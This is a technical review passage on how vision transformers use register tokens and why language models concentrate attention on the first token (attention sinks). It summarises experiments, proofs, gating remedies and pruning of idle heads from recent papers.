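The paper's remedy doesn't settle the question either. It builds the image's summary vector directly from the patches, choosing for each dimension the patches whose values change least under a smoothing filter. This raised the ViT's box score to 55.1% and removed the long vectors. It could have worked because the summary now leaves out much of the background, or because training no longer acts on a separate [CLS] vector, so there is less useful information for the patches to copy.

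Diffusion transformers generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. During training, every patch has to predict its own part of the result. In *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026) found no consistent group of high-norm patches in these networks. They suggest that the training objective leaves no patch free for other work. This supports the idea that networks repurpose patches that aren't otherwise needed during training.

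### What do registers hold?

Registers contain information about the image's class, but it seems to duplicate what is available elsewhere. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained classifiers on [CLS] and the average of the patches from three sizes of DINOv2. Adding the four registers to these inputs changed accuracy from 82.28% to 82.12% in the small network, from 85.07% to 84.92% in the base network and from 86.62% to 86.74% in the large one.

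Registers may be more useful for capturing an image's general appearance. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct images from the output of DINOv2 and DINOv3. Some decoders received only the patches, while others also received the four registers. On 50,000 ImageNet images, adding the registers reduced the squared pixel error by 3.28% for DINOv2 and 2.96% for DINOv3.

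Much of the benefit of adding the registers came from colour. A linear probe on the average DINOv2 patch explained 73.5% of the variation in an image's mean colour, and adding the registers raised this to 82.0%. The registers also helped when the probe could use every patch separately. A decoder that received only the registers recovered some colour and texture but lost most of the objects and the layout.

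Drexlin and colleagues then swapped registers while keeping the patches and the decoder fixed. When the registers came from a recoloured version of the picture, the reconstruction's average colour shifted towards that version's. When they came from a different scene, such as daytime towers for a picture of a city at dusk, the reconstruction's brightness shifted towards that of the other scene in 19 of 20 cases.

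This is an intervention, so it shows that the decoder uses the registers' values, but the decoder is a separate network that the researchers trained to read them. DINOv2 itself might not use the colour information in its registers, just as OpenCLIP did not need the class information in its high-norm patches.

A high-norm patch both has a long vector and stores image-wide information, but in the diffusion transformers different registers took on these two jobs. These networks had no long patch vectors, yet when Starodubcev and colleagues added registers, some of these developed long vectors. They trained a probe to predict the image's class from individual registers at the fifth of 12 layers. Its accuracy was about 90% on some registers, 40% on others and 2% on the worst. The registers with the longest vectors had the lowest accuracy. They seem to take on the length and carry almost no content,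 while the shorter ones attend to different parts of the scene, such as a bird, a branch or the background. These networks usually generate images from a class label, so a register with high accuracy could simply be holding that label.

Registers also improved the generated images, as measured by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). In the base-size network that works directly on pixels, registers reduced FID from 7.39 to 5.30 after 200 passes through the training data, and from 4.80 to 3.80 after 600. The benefit was smaller in a network that works on compressed images (10.40 to 9.40), and registers made the results worse in one that generates DINOv2 features (6.58 to 7.48).

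The effect of registers also depends on the layer at which they enter. In a 12-layer network, adding them after the fourth layer improved the FID from 11.1 without registers to 6.45. When they were present from the first layer, the FID was 11.9. Starodubcev and colleagues suspect that the early layers have too little meaningful content for registers to collect.

Getting rid of high-norm patches can't explain these gains, and it may not explain some gains in image recognition either. Baxevanakis and colleagues compared released DINOv2 networks with and without registers. Accuracy was 0.50 points higher with registers in the small network and 0.39 points higher in the giant one, even though only the giant one had high-norm patches without registers. The networks were trained separately and the differences are small, so chance could account for part of them.

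Some image generators add several copies of the class label to the sequence as extra tokens, to specify what the network should draw. In the diffusion experiments, these tokens also took on an unplanned job. Starodubcev and colleagues found that some of them grew long vectors and others held general information about the image, as registers do. Registers with no label in them lowered the base network's FID after 200 passes from 7.39 to 5.30. With the class tokens it was 4.71, so almost four fifths of the improvement didn't require the extra label information.

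Designers have since begun to use registers deliberately to carry information. VGGT-Ω, a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from sets of images, has 16 registers for each image. In a quarter of the layers that connect the images, only the registers can exchange information across images. They pass it on to their own image's patches in later layers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *VGGT-Ω* that this restriction saved about 23% of the computation in the main part of the network, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Restricting all of those layers to registers made the model considerably worse.

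The registers in this model also feed into the part that estimates camera positions, so training directly pushes them to hold useful content. But the unchanged accuracy alone doesn't prove that the registers carry much information between images, because three quarters of the connecting layers still let every token communicate. Comparing the model with one that leaves out the restricted layers would show how much the registers contribute in those layers. Wang and colleagues found that registers also improved models that control robots.

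## Why do language models send most of their attention to the first token?

In most large language models, many attention heads give much of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. The most likely reason is that softmax gives a head no direct way to add nothing. When no token matches a head's query well, the head can still add almost nothing by attending to a token with a tiny value vector, and training usually gives the first token such a vector. Experiments that change the attention formula support this explanation well. It is less certain what a network gains from so many idle heads.

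### From separator tokens to attention sinks

Researchers first noticed the pattern in BERT. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found that many of BERT's heads attended mainly to special tokens. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of over 200 studies by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), early heads favoured [CLS], middle heads favoured the separator [SEP], and deep heads favoured punctuation. Clark and colleagues interpreted the attention to [SEP] as a "no-op", a computing term for an instruction that does nothing. Vig and Belinkov described a similar pattern that year as "null attention". In 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues linked such heads to tokens whose value vectors are close to zero.

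Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" later in 2023, while studying how models generate very long texts. To save memory, a model can store the keys and values of only its most recent tokens. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) recount in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that this worked until the first few tokens were no longer stored, and then the model's predictions suddenly became far worse. Keeping the first four tokens as well solved the problem.

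In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. They found sinks in 77% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and 99% of those in Llama 3 8B. On random tokens, the shares were still 70% and 91%, so sinks depend little on the meaning of the input. Even a model with 14 million parameters had some.

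A model can have sinks in a high share of its heads without sending an equally high share of its attention to the first token. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average, and 83% in one layer, in a model with 15 billion parameters.

### How a head can add almost nothing

A head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens still adds the average of their value vectors, which is usually not zero. It can add almost nothing by putting nearly all its attention on a token with a tiny value vector.

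When one token dominates, this is the only way to get a tiny output. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that if a head gives a sink *s* at least 1 − ε of its attention, no value vector is longer than *V*, and the head's output is no longer than δ, then

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

If the other tokens get a share ε of the attention and no value vector is longer than *V*, those tokens together contribute at most ε*V* to the output, so they can't cancel a long contribution from the sink. For example, if the sink gets 95% of the attention, the longest value vector has length 4 and the output has length at most 0.1, then the sink's value vector can't be longer than about 0.32.

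Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens, even though its residual-stream vector was much longer. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* examines a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. In the paper's example, the start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest, so the head makes a large update when the previous token is an apostrophe and almost none when it isn't.

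How well a sink works depends on how many other tokens compete with it. If its score before softmax (its logit) is *s* and there are *n* other keys with a score of 0, the sink's share of the attention is

$$A_{\text{sink}} = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+n}.$$

If the sink scores 10 and every other key scores 0, $e^{s}$ is about 22,026. With 1,000 other keys, the sink gets 22,026/23,026 of the attention, or about 96%. With 100,000, it gets about 18%, and the head adds 82% of the text's average value vector. The sink's score would have to rise by ln 100, from 10 to about 14.6, to bring its share back to 96%.

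Gu and colleagues tested whether the sink's value vector has to be small. They trained models with about 60 million parameters and gave every head an extra learned key that didn't belong to any token. They fixed the key's value vector during training and varied its length from model to model.

| Length of the extra value vector | Heads with a sink at the extra key | Heads with a sink at the first token | Validation loss |
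|---|---|---|---|
| No extra key | – | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% | 3.72 |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% | 3.72 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% | 3.71 |

When the extra value vector was zero, the sink moved from the first token to the extra key. As the value vector got longer, heads stopped using the extra key and the first token became the sink again. This is strong evidence for the no-op account, because the experiment changed only what a head would add by attending to the extra key. Heads also used the extra key far more often than they had used the first token, which suggests that small models could use more no-ops than they learn to produce.

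At least in vision transformers, some sinks affect the output instead of acting as no-ops. In DINOv2-g, Fesser and colleagues found a group of no-op sinks, mostly in the early and middle layers, with value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Another group, mainly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to many tokens. They call this broadcasting. Setting the sinks' value vectors to zero had little effect for the no-op group but changed the final patch vectors for the broadcasting group.

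This test was not run on language models. Under a causal mask, a start token can't attend to the tokens after it, so its vector is the same for every text and can't give later tokens any information about the text. If a text begins with a word instead of a start token, a sink on that word could in principle pass on information about it.

### What might idle heads be good for?

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* proposes that sinks protect a network from over-mixing. Every attention layer mixes information from different tokens. Over many layers and long texts, the tokens' vectors could become so similar that the network could no longer tell them apart. A head that attends to a sink leaves the vectors mostly as they were.

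The argument starts from how much a small change to token *i* at the input can affect token *j* after *L* layers:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)} .$$

A path is a chain of tokens through which the change could travel, one step per layer. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention on one step, summed over the heads, plus a term for a token's direct connection to itself. *C* limits how much any layer can magnify a change. The steps along a path are multiplied together, so three attention steps of 0.5 give 0.125, while three of 0.05 give 0.000125. A strong sink shrinks these products because it leaves little attention for steps between ordinary tokens.

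This is an upper limit, and the derivation doesn't account for how changing a token also changes the attention weights. The derivation shows how a sink could reduce mixing but doesn't show that networks form sinks for that reason. An experiment on Gemma 7B gives more direct support. Changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", altered the other tokens' vectors much more when the start token was missing. But removing a token the model normally receives could disturb it in other ways.

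If sinks limit mixing, they should be more common in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The three sizes of Llama 3.1 fit the first prediction. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, 46% of the 1,024 heads in the 8B model had a sink at the start token, compared with 73% of the 5,120 heads in the 70B model and 78% of the 16,128 in the 405B model. Another possible explanation is that larger models have more specialised heads, which are not needed for most texts.

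The effect of context length is easier to isolate, because the researchers trained models with about 120 million parameters on the same total number of tokens but with different context lengths. Sinks barely formed at a context of 128 tokens and became much more common at longer contexts. The models reached similar losses, so a model can learn to predict short texts about as well without sinks.

A model can come to rely heavily on its sink. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model with a start token always in first place, then removed the token at test time. The share of heads with a sink at the first position fell from 91% to 0.05%, and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, roughly the difference between choosing among 15 equally likely next tokens and choosing among 1,900. The start token carried no information about the text, so the model must have depended on it for something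 else, most plausibly as a fixed target for attention.

The effect of removing the start token depends heavily on how it appeared in training. In another model, attention couldn't cross between documents, and the start token marked the beginning of each document but wasn't always first in the sequence. Removing it reduced the share of heads with a sink from 83% to 50%, but the loss only rose from 2.67 to 2.68.

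Mistral-7B doesn't fit easily with the idea that language models need sinks. Its sinks almost vanish without the start token, yet Peng and colleagues found that its loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, on texts of up to 64 tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the next token takes over as the sink, the loss rose from 2.66 to 2.79. The researchers point out that Mistral used sliding-window attention, so later tokens in a long text could no longer attend to the start token. Mistral may have learned another way to keep heads inactive, though they leave that for future work. The result also doesn't show whether the model would do as well on long texts, where over-mixing should be worse.

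### A task that softmax cannot solve without a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a sink. In the example task, each sequence has a start token followed by tokens with random content, one of which is marked as the trigger. The network must output zero at every position except the trigger, where it must output the average of the tokens after the start token, up to and including the trigger. If the sequence is the start token, then *z*, then a trigger *t*, the correct output at *t* is (*z* + *t*)/2.

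The main theorem covers a network with one layer and one softmax head. As the network's worst error approaches zero, the share of attention that goes to the start token must approach one at every position except the trigger. More exactly, for any small ε and δ there is an error level below which every such position gives the start token at least 1 − ε of its attention, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

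1. The start token can attend only to itself, and the correct output there is zero. Its value vector must therefore be close to zero.
2. Suppose the head gives a fixed share of its attention to some ordinary token *z* at a position where the output should be zero. In a shorter sequence, *z* would get at least as large a share, because adding tokens can only lower the existing softmax weights. In a very short sequence, nothing else could cancel what *z* contributes, so its value vector must be close to zero as well.
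3. If this happens for more than a negligible share of tokens, it must happen for two tokens *z* and *z′* that clearly differ in one coordinate and match in the rest of their content. Place each of them just before the same trigger. The correct outputs at the trigger differ by (*z* − *z′*)/2.
4. The head has reduced both tokens' values to almost nothing, so the trigger's own value vector is all that remains in the output. The two outputs can differ noticeably only along that vector's direction. By choosing a coordinate that points elsewhere, the proof shows that at least one output must be wrong.

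The head needs the ordinary tokens' values to compute the average at the trigger, so it can't set them to zero. It has to send its attention to the start token instead.

A weaker theorem covers networks with several attention layers. At least one layer must have a near-total sink at one or more positions other than the trigger, but it could be any layer.

ReLU attention avoids the problem. Instead of applying softmax, it sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of tokens so far, excluding the start token. The weights don't have to sum to one, so they can all be zero. Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer ReLU network that solves the task exactly without attending to the start token. Its scores are equal and positive at the trigger and zero everywhere else. The proof for softmax also extends to other attention formulas if the weights always sum to at least some positive constant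 and adding a token never raises an existing weight.

Networks trained on sequences of 16 tokens matched the theory. The softmax network put almost all its attention on the start token at every position except the trigger, while the ReLU network put almost none on the start token and was about as accurate. In a softmax network with four layers of four heads, one head had no sink but others did.

The task resembles what some real heads do. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B has a trigger and a default, and Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text. But the theorems apply only to networks made of single-head attention layers. In a full transformer, other heads or a feed-forward layer could cancel an unwanted output, and a small unwanted output might do no harm. The start token is also the only token in the task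 with fixed content, which makes it the natural place for a sink, whereas real models sometimes form sinks at full stops or line breaks too. The theorems therefore explain why a softmax head with an on-off job would need a null target, but they don't show that language models need as many sinks as they have.

### How do trained networks build a sink?

To attract attention from almost every position, a token needs a key that matches almost any query. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys in Llama 3 8B were shorter than those of other tokens but pointed in nearly the same direction as the queries, which made their dot products with the queries large.

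When Gu and colleagues trained their own small models, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. They could also move the sink from its usual place at the first token by changing the training data. If the first two tokens of every training sequence were random, the sink usually formed at the second token. If the same token always appeared in second or third place, the sink formed there.

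Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink through the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the first position's vector into a signal with three extremely large coordinates. Later layers' key matrices read those coordinates, producing a key that aligns with the query bias, a learned vector that each head adds to every query. The part of the attention score that comes from this bias is

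$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot (W_K x_j),$$

where $b_Q$ is the query bias, $W_K$ the head's key matrix and $x_j$ the vector at token *j*. The formula doesn't involve the token that is attending, so a large value at the first position attracts attention from every later token.

They tested this account by changing one part at a time and measuring the average attention to the first token in layers 4 to 11. They counted only attention from the second half of each text, because early tokens have few other tokens to attend to.

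| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's word vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Remove the query biases | 0.251 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
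| Stop keys from reading the three large coordinates | 0.367 |
| Stop keys from reading three random coordinates | 0.563 |

The first token's position matters much more than which word it is. Swapping the raw position vectors after the feed-forward step had almost no effect, which shows that later layers respond to the processed signal. Almost half of the attention remained without the query biases, and about two thirds remained when the keys had no access to the large coordinates, so other parts of the network must also contribute. Ran-Milo and colleagues call every part of the circuit necessary, which is too strong for some parts.

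Llama models have no learned position vectors of this kind, so Peng and colleagues looked for another source. They found one in the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector, while later tokens average several. Averaging vectors that point in different directions makes the result shorter. If all value vectors have length one and any two have an expected dot product of $a^2$, the expected squared length of the output is

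$$a^2 + (1-a^2)\sum_j p_j^2,$$

where $p_j$ is the attention to token *j*. For the first token, the sum is 1 and so is the length. With $a = 0.5$, a token that spreads its attention evenly over four tokens gets a squared length of 0.44, or a length of about 0.66. The real differences are smaller but follow the same pattern. Without a start token, the output of Llama-3.1-8B's first attention layer had an average length of 0.87 at the first position, 0.73 four tokens later and 0.59 at the 65th.

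The feed-forward networks in the first two layers then amplify this difference. They give the first token a very long vector that points in almost the same direction whatever the word is. This explains how Llama can form a new sink so quickly after losing its start token.

Neither circuit can exist in every model that has sinks. Many models with sinks have no query biases, and Gu and colleagues found that models trained without any position information still had sinks in about 20% of heads, compared with 18% in their standard model. Both circuits also use feed-forward networks, but Ran-Milo and colleagues cite work that found sinks in transformers without them. A model trained without a part can therefore form a sink by other means, even if removing that part from a trained model would destroy its sink. This suggests that something the networks share, such as softmax, causes sinks, rather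 than any one circuit.

### What happens when heads can switch themselves off?

If heads use sinks because softmax weights must sum to one, removing that requirement should remove the sinks. Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing the exponential function in softmax with a sigmoid, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. With the weights rescaled to sum to one, 30.2% of heads had a sink. Without rescaling, only 0.4% did, and the loss was slightly lower (3.70 against 3.74). In models with one billion parameters, 45.1% of heads had a sink with softmax and 2.5% with the sigmoid without rescaling, at similar losses (3.07 and 3.10).

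A gentler change is to keep softmax but add a learned number to its denominator. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as multiplying the ordinary attention weights by a gate. Let *Z* be the sum of $e^{s_t}$ over all tokens, *b* the learned number and σ the sigmoid function. Then

$$\frac{e^{s_t}}{Z+e^{b}} = \frac{e^{s_t}}{Z}\cdot\frac{Z}{Z+e^{b}} = \frac{e^{s_t}}{Z}\cdot\sigma(\ln Z - b).$$

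With 1,000 scores of 0 and *b* = 10, the gate lets through about 4% of the head's output, the same share the other keys received when the sink had a score of 10. A sink whose value is zero therefore already works as a gate. In an ordinary model, the sink's score also depends on the query, so the gate can be open for one token and nearly closed for the next.

Qiu and colleagues built the gate directly into the network. After a head has computed its output *Y* for a token, the network multiplies it by a gate calculated from that token's own vector *X*:

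$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW).$$

Here *W* is a learned matrix and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number. A gate near zero brings the head's output close to zero without a sink. The experiments used several versions of a 15-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better.

| Gate | Attention to the first token | Largest activation (average over layers) | Perplexity |
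|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for each number in a head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Same gates for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Learned gate that ignores the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Gate that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

Only the two versions that gave each head its own gate, based on the current token, nearly removed the sink. The weaker versions fell short, as the no-op account predicts, because they can't switch off individual heads as needed. A gate that can't go below 0.5 never switches a head off, and it left the sink almost unchanged. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token a head attends *to*, so it can't switch the head off for one query and on for another. A gate shared by all heads can't switch one off while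 leaving the others on.

The table also shows that sinks don't depend on extreme activations. Gating the value vectors reduced the largest activation by almost 90%, yet the first token still received 30% of the attention.

But removing sinks is not the main reason for the better predictions. The gate that can't go below 0.5 gave almost half of the full improvement in perplexity with the sink intact. Sharing gates across heads gave 85% of the improvement, although the first token kept 30% of the attention. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate being nonlinear, which lets the network compute things that two successive linear maps can't. Normalising each head's output, without a gate, reduced perplexity to 5.847. The extra parameters don't explain much of the gain either. A model with one gate per head has only 1.6 million extra parameters, but it did better than ungated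 models with 50 to 400 million extra.

Peng and colleagues got a similar improvement by strengthening the sink. Their method reserves a small set of coordinates for the first token at every layer and leaves the rest for all other tokens, so the network can easily tell the first token from the others. They compared it with gating in models with about one billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens at three learning rates. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks, with the share of heads that had a sink in brackets.

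| Learning rate | Standard model | Gated attention | Forced sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 52.3 (54%) | 54.6 (0.5%) | 54.6 (71%) |
| 0.0004 | 53.4 (68%) | 55.4 (0.8%) | 55.4 (75%) |
| 0.0005 | 54.0 (33%) | 56.0 (not given) | 55.9 (76%) |

The two methods had opposite effects on sinks but nearly the same effect on quality. Both also reduce extreme activations, which may partly explain why they are useful. Peng and colleagues' results include exceptions to their conclusion that more sinks consistently go with better scores. The standard model scored best at the learning rate where it had the fewest sinks. At the middle learning rate, training the model without having it predict a word from the start token reduced the share of heads with a sink from 68% to 55%, but the average score rose from 53.4 to 53.9.

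Gating helped most clearly on texts longer than those used in training. Qiu and colleagues trained their models to handle 32,000 tokens, and at that length the gated model scored 79.8 on a long-text benchmark and the standard one 79.5. They then extended both to 128,000 tokens by adjusting how the models represent position, without further training, and the scores fell to 58.8 for the gated model and 31.7 for the standard one. They suggest that the adjustment hurt the standard model more because it disrupts attention scores, which sinks depend on and gates don't. This explanation fits the softmax example, where a fixed score becomes much less effective as the text grows, but they didn't test it separately.

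Some newer language models include gates. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes them in the quarter of Qwen3.5's layers that use full attention, and Rizwan and colleagues report that Kimi K3 has them in its 24 global attention layers. But gates may not remove sinks at every scale, since Rizwan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect in models with only about a million parameters. In vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues found that gating removed the no-op sinks but increased the number of sinks that broadcast a shared vector, a function that gates don't make unnecessary.

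## Do attention heads that point at the first token do any work?

Some do, and the same head can be active on one text and idle on another. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) describe a head in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B that sends most of its attention to the first token on Wikipedia text but attends to other tokens on computer code from GitHub. When they set its output to zero, the model's predictions became much worse on code but hardly changed on Wikipedia, so a test on Wikipedia alone would suggest that the head is useless.

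Guo and colleagues had predicted such heads from a one-layer network trained on strings of characters. Three of the 64 characters were triggers. The character after a trigger repeated the one before the trigger, while the character after any non-trigger was drawn from fixed probabilities. The network's only head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the start token everywhere else. Setting the head's output to zero made copying worse than guessing but didn't affect the other predictions. A head can therefore switch between working and idling from one token to the next.

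Training tends to make the idle state more extreme. Attention moves towards a token with a harmless value vector, and that attention in turn pushes the value vector closer to zero. In a simplified version of the network, the sink's score α grows with training time *t* as

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \propto e^{-2\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha \approx \tfrac12 \ln t .$$

The sink's score grows more slowly as training continues, but it never stops growing. Training a hundred times longer adds about 2.3 to the score, which multiplies the sink's weight before normalisation by ten. Guo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in OLMo 7B, where the sink's score rose and its value vector shrank between training steps 10,000 and 100,000.

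### How many heads are idle at once?

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) call a head inactive if zeroing its output does almost no harm. They tested 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. As a model processed each question, they scored all its heads, zeroed those beyond a threshold and recorded the answer, so the set of zeroed heads could change with every question.

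They compared 12 scores, based on six quantities:

- average attention to the first token
- how concentrated the head's attention is on a few tokens
- length of the first token's value vector
- average length of all the value vectors
- length of the head's output at the last token
- average length of the head's output over all tokens

Each quantity gave two scores, the raw value and that value divided by the average for the heads in the same layer. For example, a head whose outputs are a tenth as long as its layer's average scores 0.1 on relative output length.

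The table shows the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original model's.

| Model | Chosen by attention to the first token | Chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

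Scoring heads by their attention to the first token missed inactive heads amounting to more than 7% of all heads. Relative output length was the best score for eight of the models. The comparison is a little unfair because first-token attention is compared with the best of eleven other scores, chosen using the same questions. But Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also report results for relative output length alone on three models. Using that score removed 8.6% of heads on average, compared with 2.6% using first-token attention.

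One reason for the gap is that the sink isn't always the first token. OLMo 2 models often use a second sink later in the text, and Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token. Flagging 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU required a first-token attention threshold of 0.077, which is so low that it included heads that barely attended to that token. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the threshold was 0.265. The thresholds for relative output length were much closer together, at 0.457 on MMLU and 0.435 on PIQA. The other reason is that a head can attend mostly to the first token and still add a long vector from the other tokens.

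The experiment shows that later layers don't depend on the heads' short outputs, at least for these questions, though it isn't surprising that zeroing short outputs does little damage. Removing many heads together also makes it unlikely that they were simply backing one another up. The tests covered only multiple-choice answers, and in longer generated text, wrongly removing one head could spoil the rest of the text.

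### Removing heads for good

The 12% figure does not mean that a model could permanently lose 12% of its heads, because different heads can be idle on different inputs. If a model had 1,000 heads and each was idle on a different 12% of inputs, about 120 could be removed on a typical input, but permanently deleting any one of them would harm the model's performance on the other 88%. Choosing which heads to remove by their output also doesn't save computation, since the model has to compute that output first.

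Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, argue that many sink heads can nevertheless be removed permanently. They scored each head by its average attention to the start token on MMLU questions, then removed heads one at a time from three models. Removing high-scoring heads, which were mostly in the deeper layers, hardly changed MMLU accuracy. They then pruned the highest-scoring heads together and tested the models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written solutions.

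| Model | Pruning ratio for multiple choice | Multiple choice, before and after | GSM8K, before and after 12.5% pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 39.2% → 26.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 71.5% → 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 49.1% → 44.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 86.1% → 31.7% |

Average multiple-choice accuracy mostly held up, although Llama's MMLU accuracy fell from 65.3% to 52.4%. Qwen3-4B lost almost two thirds of its accuracy on GSM8K. Sok and colleagues had picked the heads using MMLU, so they may have deleted some that do little on exam questions but contribute to written arithmetic, much like Guo and colleagues' code head. Small errors also have more chances to build up in a written solution. Pruning by sink score did better on GSM8K than two standard methods based on weights and activations, which left Qwen3-4B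 with 1.7% and 18.8% accuracy. The sink score is a useful guide for making models smaller, but the deleted heads were evidently doing some work.

Removing a single head can also do noticeable harm. In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes video, audio and text as input. They removed one head at a time and tested whether sounds misled the model about what was in a video. Two of the heads put almost the same share of their attention on the sink, 0.76 and 0.78. Accuracy rose by 0.88 percentage points without the first head and fell by 3.43 points without the second. It also fell by 2.55 points without a head whose share was 0.88. They picked these examples from heads that had helped or hurt, and the gains are small enough to be chance, but the losses are less likely to be.

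The two studies are compatible, because an average sink score doesn't show when a head attends to the sink. A score of 0.88 could come from a head that gives the sink 88% of its attention at every token, or from one that gives it all of its attention at 88% of tokens and none at the rest. Deleting the second kind of head might hurt the model's performance. A high sink score makes it more likely that a model can do without a head on a given task, but the score alone can't show whether that is true of a particular head.

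### Why the token can matter more than the heads

The experiments in the previous section showed that removing the start token can ruin a model's predictions, yet many of the heads that attend to it can be removed with little harm. These findings are compatible because removing the token changes a head's output differently from removing the head itself.

Suppose a head gives the sink a share 1 − ε of its attention, and the sink's value vector $v_s$ is close to zero. Let *m* be the average of the other tokens' value vectors, weighted by how the head divides the rest of its attention. The head's output is

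$$o = (1-\varepsilon)\,v_s + \varepsilon m \approx \varepsilon m .$$

Suppose a head gives a share ε of its attention to tokens other than the first, and the first token's value vector is negligible. The head's output is then ε*m*, where *m* is the attention-weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. Removing the head changes the output by ε‖*m*‖. Removing the first token makes softmax divide all the attention among the other tokens, so the output grows from ε*m* to *m*, a change of (1 − ε)‖*m*‖. If ε is 0.04, the second change is 24 times as large as the first. Removing the token also increases the output of every other head that used it as a sink.

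Deleting an idle head therefore changes the network little, but deleting the start token can prevent the head from staying idle. Llama-3.1-8B avoids most of the damage because the next token becomes the sink. A direct test would be to take a model that depends on the start token and remove both the token and the heads that are idle on that input. If this account is right, the loss should be much smaller than when only the token is removed.

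In one experiment, Yoo and colleagues came close to removing only the token's role as a sink. They set the largest coordinate of the sink's key to zero, which nearly eliminated the attention the sink received but left all the heads in place. Accuracy fell from 65.8% to 61.3% on one video benchmark and from 54.1% to 48.6% on another. They conclude that the sink's keys carry meaningful information, but a simpler explanation is that the heads could no longer idle and added unwanted content instead.

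Removing attention sinks seems to harm image generators less. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image diffusion transformer. At every denoising step, they found the token that received the most attention in each head of layer 12 and blocked attention to it. Over 553 prompts, the score for how well the image matched the prompt fell by 0.0005, well within the 0.002 they had set as negligible. Scores from a model that predicts which images people prefer did not change significantly either.

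Masking did change the images, however. In a comparison on 64 prompts, masking the most-attended token altered the picture about six times as much as masking a random one (0.347 against 0.053 on a measure of visual difference). Masking ten or more of the most-attended tokens also lowered predicted preference further than random masking did. These tokens therefore affect which picture the network produces, though they have little effect on whether it fits the prompt.

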